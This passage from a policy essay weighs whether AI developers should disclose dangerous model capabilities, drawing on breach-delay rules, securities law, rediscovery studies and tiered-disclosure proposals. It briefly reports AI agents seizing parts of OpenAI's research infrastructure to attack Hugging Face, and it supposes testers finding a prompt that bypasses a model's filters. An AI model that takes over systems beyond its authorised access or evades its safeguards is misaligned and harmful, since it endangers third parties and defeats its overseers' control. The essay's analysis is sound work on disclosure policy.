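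For example, AT&T learned on 19 April 2024 that hackers claimed to have copied its customers' call records. The Justice Department approved delays on 9 May and 5 June, and AT&T told the public on 12 July, 84 days after learning of the claim. The records covered nearly all of its mobile customers, who could not protect themselves in the meantime. But the delay had a named approver and a time limit, and AT&T revealed both approvals when it disclosed the breach.

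The European rule gives companies much more discretion. A company listed in the EU must publish inside information, meaning precise, unpublished facts that would probably move its share price, as soon as possible. It may delay on its own responsibility if it can keep the information confidential and hasn't told the public something that contrasts with it. If a sufficiently accurate rumour shows that the information has leaked, the company must publish as soon as possible. It normally tells the regulator about the delay only after publishing. The rule makes sense for merger talks, where early news could ruin the deal, but it would be a weak safeguard if the company were withholding information about a danger to other people.

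SB 53 may need a delay clause less than these laws do. Its reports go to officials in confidence, so filing on time doesn't have to alert an attacker or interfere with an investigation. If California required developers to announce incidents publicly, the Attorney General's power to delay cyber disclosures would be a better model than an open-ended police request.

### What a stock market listing adds

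Anthropic has been a listed company since 19 November 2026, and OpenAI has filed confidentially for a listing. American securities law does not require listed companies to disclose everything that would interest investors. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that pure silence does not violate the SEC's main antifraud rule on misleading statements, although half-truths can. A listed developer could therefore say nothing about a newly discovered hacking ability unless another rule required it to speak. But it would take a considerable risk by telling investors that its next model was ready for launch when its own tests suggested otherwise.

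The same applies to warnings about risk. Google discovered in 2018 that a software bug had exposed users' data on its social network, but its parent company, Alphabet, later told investors that its risks had not materially changed. In 2021, a federal appeals court allowed a lawsuit over that statement to proceed. A developer might face a similar claim if it warns that its models "could" break into other companies' systems when one already has. Shareholders can sue over misleading statements whether or not an incident meets a state's definition of a catastrophe.

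The SEC's four-day rule would cover some incidents that SB 53 misses. It applies to unauthorised events on or through a company's own information systems that put those systems or the information in them at risk. In July, AI agents took over parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and used them to attack Hugging Face. If OpenAI had been listed and had decided on Monday 20 July that the incident was material, it would have had to tell investors by Friday 24 July. It is unclear whether the SEC would treat the actions of a company's own model as unauthorised. A test result showing that a model could break into a hospital's computer systems would not trigger the rule, because nothing would have happened to the company's own systems.

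A stock market listing could also complicate staged disclosure. Under the SEC's Regulation FD, a company that gives important unpublished information to certain investors or financial professionals generally has to make it public, unless the recipients have agreed to keep it confidential. A developer that warns a bank about a new capability before telling the market may therefore want the bank to sign a confidentiality agreement. People who have the unpublished information also can't lawfully use it to trade the company's shares.

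A long-standing SEC rule also requires companies to leave classified information out of their filings. The rule would keep the result of a classified hacking test out of a listed developer's annual report, but it would not let the company mislead investors about tests it had run itself.

If a developer listed its shares in the EU, it might have to disclose a dangerous capability. Suppose its tests found one that forced it to postpone its most important model by a year. The postponement would probably move the share price, so the developer would have to announce it as soon as possible or meet the conditions for delaying the announcement. It could probably announce the postponement without explaining how the model does anything dangerous.

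## Whether knowledge of a dangerous capability should be withheld

Arguments for restricting access to a model, such as Landolt and colleagues' game between attackers and defenders, don't show that its developer should also keep its capabilities secret. Secrecy is justified only if publishing the capability would help attackers, nobody else would find or reveal it in the meantime, and defenders would use the extra time, since the delay achieves nothing if they don't. It also depends on whoever imposed the delay ending it once the reason for it has lapsed, because otherwise it could continue for years.

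### Would publication help attackers?

An attacker has many ways to do harm and must work out which are worth trying. Bostrom uses the term "attention hazard" for the risk that pointing out a promising option, even one that is already public knowledge, makes that search easier. If a developer announces that its model is unusually good at attacking the software of water utilities, criminals with a similar model learn that those utilities are a promising target.

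Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked when a publication helps attackers more than defenders. On their account, attackers gain only from knowledge that they can use and couldn't have got another way. A state intelligence agency may already know what a paper reveals, and an amateur may not understand it, but a competent criminal gang could learn a lot. Shevlane and Dafoe call this middle range of ability the Goldilocks zone. Who benefits also depends on what the developer publishes. A scientific insight mostly helps experts, working code helps amateurs, and a trained model helps groups that can't afford to train one.

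People who favour openness often borrow an argument from computer security, that attackers will find flaws anyway and publicity gets them fixed. Shevlane and Dafoe accept this for ordinary software, where a patch often takes only weeks to write, removes the flaw completely and reaches many users automatically. They doubt that it applies to AI. In one of their examples, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. This exploited people's trust in a familiar voice, which nobody can patch. In another example, a centrifuge design helps a country make a nuclear bomb but doesn't help its neighbour build a better bunker. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would harm security on balance in a significant fraction of cases.

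The warning dates from the argument over GPT-2, when the main worry was fake text. Models can now hack, which makes AI a computer security issue again, so the warning now applies better to biology than to hacking. It also concerns research papers, which explain methods and so give attackers much more to work with than a statement that a capability exists. No public study seems to have measured what attackers learned from Anthropic's April announcement about Mythos Preview, so the size of this harm is largely guesswork.

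### Would defenders use the time?

AI Frontiers suggested that the months between when a company develops a capability and when it releases it publicly could serve as an "adaptation buffer", during which security firms could use the newest models to find and fix flaws before attackers got similar models. Mozilla did roughly this with Firefox.

But Mozilla could do so only because Anthropic had told it about the model and given it access. If a developer tells nobody, only the developer has extra time to work on defenses. The prospect of defensive work is therefore a good reason to tell some defenders early rather than stay completely silent.

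Defenders must also be able to act on what they learn. Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether a defence exists and how hard it would be to put in place everywhere. In 2003 the researcher Matt Blaze published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. He knew of no simple, fully effective remedy except giving up master keys, and someone would have had to change the locks by hand. A year's notice would have helped only owners willing to pay for that work.

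Even patches that work can be slow to arrive. By early November 2026, maintainers had patched only about 12% of the flaws Anthropic had reported. Many of the reports were probably recent, so the share should rise, but the low figure suggests that most flaws would still be unpatched after a short delay in disclosure.

### Would the secret last?

Research on software flaws offers the best numbers on how long such secrets last, though two studies reached very different results. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied a private collection of more than 200 exploits for zero-days, meaning flaws with no public patch, and checked how many of the flaws somebody else had found and disclosed. In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) examined records of more than 2,600 flaws reported to software makers and counted those that at least two parties had reported independently.

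| Flaws | Share that someone else found | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private collection | 0.87% (median) | 90 days | Ablon and Bogart |
| Private collection | 5.76% (median) | One year | Ablon and Bogart |
| Private collection | 40% | 14 years | Ablon and Bogart |
| Chrome browser | 10.8% | Until the flaw became public | Herr and colleagues |
| Firefox browser | 14% | Until the flaw became public | Herr and colleagues |
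| Android phones | 21.9% | Until the flaw became public | Herr and colleagues |
| All the software in the study | 12.7% | Until the flaw became public | Herr and colleagues |

Herr and colleagues reviewed earlier estimates of how often flaws are rediscovered, which ranged from under 1% to 9%. For Chrome and Android, more than 60% of rediscoveries came within a month of the first report. Ablon and Bogart, by contrast, estimated that the average exploit in their collection would last 6.9 years before its flaw became known.

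Much of the disagreement probably comes from what each study counted. The private collection belonged to professional exploit writers, who may look for different flaws and use different tools than people who report bugs to Google. Both studies probably also miss some rediscoveries. Herr and colleagues could count rediscoveries only until a flaw became public, because after that people have little reason to report it. Ablon and Bogart couldn't see flaws that a spy agency had found and kept to itself, which matter a great deal to anyone deciding whether a secret is safe.

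Herr and colleagues also had to correct their July 2017 paper, which had counted some duplicates that Google's testing software generated automatically or that came from a single person. Removing these lowered the rates for Chrome and Firefox slightly. The original abstract had suggested that rediscovery of flaws kept secret by the US government might account for up to a third of the zero-days detected in use each year. The October revision dropped that claim, along with a thought experiment about intelligence agencies' flaws.

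Even the lowest rate of rediscovery matters to someone keeping thousands of flaws secret. At 0.87%, others would find and disclose about 39 of Anthropic's 4,458 reported but unpatched flaws within 90 days. At 12.7%, others would find about 570 before the flaws became public. Both rates date from before AI models searched for flaws on a large scale, so they are probably higher now.

A model's general ability is harder to keep secret than a single software flaw. Two people searching a large program can easily find different flaws, but all the leading developers are trying to improve their models' coding and reasoning. Mythos Preview gained its hacking skill from those kinds of improvements, so rivals could gain the same skill without looking for it. Eighty days after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI said its GPT-5.6 Sol model was competitive with Mythos Preview on one hacking test.

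Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, put a firmer limit on secrecy because their developers can't withdraw them. If the best of these models, which are Chinese, seldom trail American models by more than six to 12 months, as Amodei estimated, a capability kept secret since Anthropic first used Mythos Preview in February 2026 would be unlikely to stay secret past February 2027. This is one company's estimate of a general lead, and particular abilities may spread faster or slower. For example, a developer that leaves virology papers out of its training data might stay further behind in biology than in coding.

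Developers sometimes argue that they may as well publish because somebody else soon will. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should set this argument aside and ask which rule they would want the whole field to follow, since nobody would hold back if everyone reasoned this way. Their reply is reasonable when the other party is a rival who might also agree to wait, but it doesn't help against an attacker, or a developer abroad, who will make the discovery regardless of the rule.

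A particular flaw or prompting technique can stay secret for months, and sometimes for years, but the existence of a general ability probably can't. Planning to hide such an ability for longer than a rival needs to catch up is unwise.

### Would the silence end?

Developers have sometimes disclosed findings once they had less reason to wait, as Anthropic did with its attack on the HAWK signature scheme. A finding that Anthropic's own model is dangerous would be a harder test of its willingness to disclose, because HAWK wasn't its product and the attack made the company look good.

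A company might stay silent about a biological capability because the details could help terrorists or because the news would alarm investors, and outsiders could not tell from the silence which reason applied. The security reason ends once defences are ready or everyone has a similar model, but the commercial reason may last until the product launches, or indefinitely.

*On closed-door AI safety research*, a partly speculative essay from 2025, collects some evidence that commercial motives affect what companies publish. The Financial Times had reported that Google DeepMind was holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. Former researchers said the company had grown wary of publishing work that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look worse than rival models. A former OpenAI policy researcher told the essay's author that it was much harder to publish a paper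 that described a problem without offering a solution. But a current OpenAI researcher said the company published most of its research on existential risk, and researchers at Anthropic said they were generally free to publish. These anecdotes are about research papers, so they are only indirect evidence of what a company would do with an alarming test result.

Secrecy can also benefit the people who administer it. Bostrom notes that policies restricting information have often served special interests, and cites the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz's argument that access to secrets gives insiders status and power. Such people may sincerely believe that publication is dangerous, so it would be a mistake to rely on working out a company's true motive. It is more practical to set an end date for the delay at the start and give someone else a say in any extension.

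*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes a procedure for deciding how much to release of research that safety researchers want to withhold. A committee that includes an independent reviewer would record who could misuse the material, how much harm they could do, whether redaction would help, how much to release, and when to reconsider. A public log would name the committee's members and the types of material withheld. Anyone could challenge the decision, and at least half of the members who heard the challenge would be new. This would make it difficult to forget that material had been withheld. But the procedure is voluntary, and where the relevant expertise is proprietary, a company's own safety team could serve in place of an outside expert.

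### The case for telling people promptly

People can prepare for a danger without knowing how to cause it. A hospital that learns models can break into networks like its own can test its backups and practise working on paper. A company that sells DNA can screen orders more strictly. Transformer's *We need to know what’s happening with AI* argues that if a model can explain new routes to biological weapons, biosecurity experts and officials need to know immediately. It quotes Peter Wildeford, co-founder of a policy institute, who wants companies to disclose capabilities sooner after noticing them. If a developer stays silent, it decides how much risk the hospital bears.

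Voters and legislators also need to know what they are regulating. If a legislature debates an AI law while companies hide their strongest models' abilities, it will write the law for weaker models. A developer could brief a few officials in confidence, which is much better than telling nobody. But then voters can't judge whether those officials responded sensibly, and the officials may be relying entirely on the company's account.

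Prompt disclosure lets other scientists check the finding. Transformer cites an independent analyst who couldn't tell from OpenAI's published biology tests whether its o1-preview model met the company's definition of high risk, and who doubted that OpenAI could tell either. Outside checks are rare even for published work. In a pilot study of ten papers on AI alignment, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, outside audit or external attempt to break its central claim, though the sample is tiny and only one person classified the papers. A secret result would be even harder to check, and an undetected error could cause a needless delay or hide a real danger.

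Silence about capabilities also matters more as the gap between internal and public models widens, because people who know only the public models will increasingly underestimate what AI can do. In August 2025, AI Frontiers expected such gaps to grow, citing an OpenAI model that had reached gold-medal standard in a leading mathematics competition but would stay inside the company for months. Charnock and colleagues report that, by Anthropic's own account, its staff became four times as productive on average with Mythos Preview. Anthropic's November pause on releasing new frontier models was for safety, but it also widens the gap while it lasts.

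There are serious objections to telling everyone at once. Early results are often wrong, and a few false alarms could teach people to ignore a real one. Charnock and colleagues add that companies may test less thoroughly if they must publish whatever they find, and that news of a rival's progress may make them race. These are good reasons to repeat a test before announcing the result and to choose carefully which details to release, but much weaker reasons to keep regulators and outside evaluators uninformed for months.

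### Telling different people different amounts

Most of the danger comes from disclosing the details of a capability, but people can often prepare with only a general warning. Several proposals therefore give different audiences different amounts of information.

In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock and colleagues list what should go into the public summaries and the private reports. Their list covers any model that does sensitive work inside the company, such as AI research, even if the public can use it too. Four disclosures have priority:

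- which worrying behaviours the company monitors and how it plans to respond
- how its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public ones, for example through a sudden improvement in hacking
- what safeguards it has
- what share of the changes to its training systems a human expert reviews, and how

The company would report whenever its use of internal models changed significantly, and at least every 90 days.

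Navaie proposes graded levels of disclosure for research evidence. At level 0, researchers publish everything, including code and test results. At level 1, they publish but remove dangerous details, such as prompts. At level 2, they share the sensitive material with vetted outsiders under agreed terms. At level 3, they immediately announce that they are withholding something and why, and release it when the risk falls. One study can use several levels at once, with a redacted paper for the public and full transcripts for a vetted team.

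*Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include leading developers, outlines three levels of disclosure. The public would normally learn the research question, the general method, the main findings and the study's limitations. Trusted networks, which can include officials, researchers and other developers, would also get the detailed methods and a full account of the threat. Information about specific weaknesses in a model would go only to people who need it to make a decision, but it could be shared more widely after a fix or a preset time, such as 12 months.

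Suppose a developer tests an internal model with 100 novices, 50 who use the model and 50 who use only the internet. Fifteen of the model users write a workable plan for a laboratory procedure that could help make a dangerous virus, compared with four of the others. The testers also discover a prompt that gets past the model's filters. The three proposals would distribute this information roughly as follows.

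| Audience | Charnock and colleagues | Navaie | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public | The model is well ahead of public ones in biology; a general account of its safeguards | The 15-to-4 result without the tasks; a log of what is missing and when the committee will reconsider | The overall risk level and the type of test, perhaps without the model's name |
| Outside evaluators | Detailed results in confidence | The tasks and transcripts, if vetted | Detailed methods and the threat; the filter weakness if they need it |
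| Government | A detailed private report | The same as evaluators, if vetted | The same as evaluators |
| Rival developers | The public report | The public version, unless vetted | Detailed methods and the threat, but not the filter weakness |

All three keep the tasks and the filter weakness from the public, which largely answers the worry about helping attackers. They don't remove the attention hazard, since a would-be attacker still learns that models have become useful for biology. Only evaluators the developer trusts could check the result. A rival could learn enough under the Forum's tiers to test its own model for the same ability, but the public report that Charnock and colleagues recommend might contain too little detail for that.

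Hospitals and DNA suppliers would benefit less from a private report shared within a trusted network. A supplier might be included in the network, but a hospital would get only the public version, and it couldn't decide what to stock from the words "high risk in biology". Someone, probably a health agency, would need to turn the private report into practical advice that leaves out the method.

Some experts the Forum consulted want companies to disclose more when they claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability, because outsiders need to check the claim. Under the Forum's tiers, a company whose model crosses a danger threshold may publish little beyond the overall risk level. This makes sense for security, but it gives the public the most evidence about the least worrying models. A company could also use the exception to hide an embarrassing result.

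Of the proposals discussed here, Navaie's review date and the 90-day reports best address the risk that a capability is kept secret indefinitely, but neither can guarantee that a report is honest. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could understate its models' abilities if nobody else can examine them, so their proposal works much better with an independent evaluator based inside the company.

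Partial disclosure is hardest when the idea itself is dangerous, for example if a model discovers a kind of attack that nobody had thought of. Even announcing that something has been withheld might prompt people to look for it. The developer could tell the officials and evaluators who can act on the discovery, publish a hash of the finding as later evidence of when it knew, and have an outsider decide, after a fixed period, whether to extend the secrecy.
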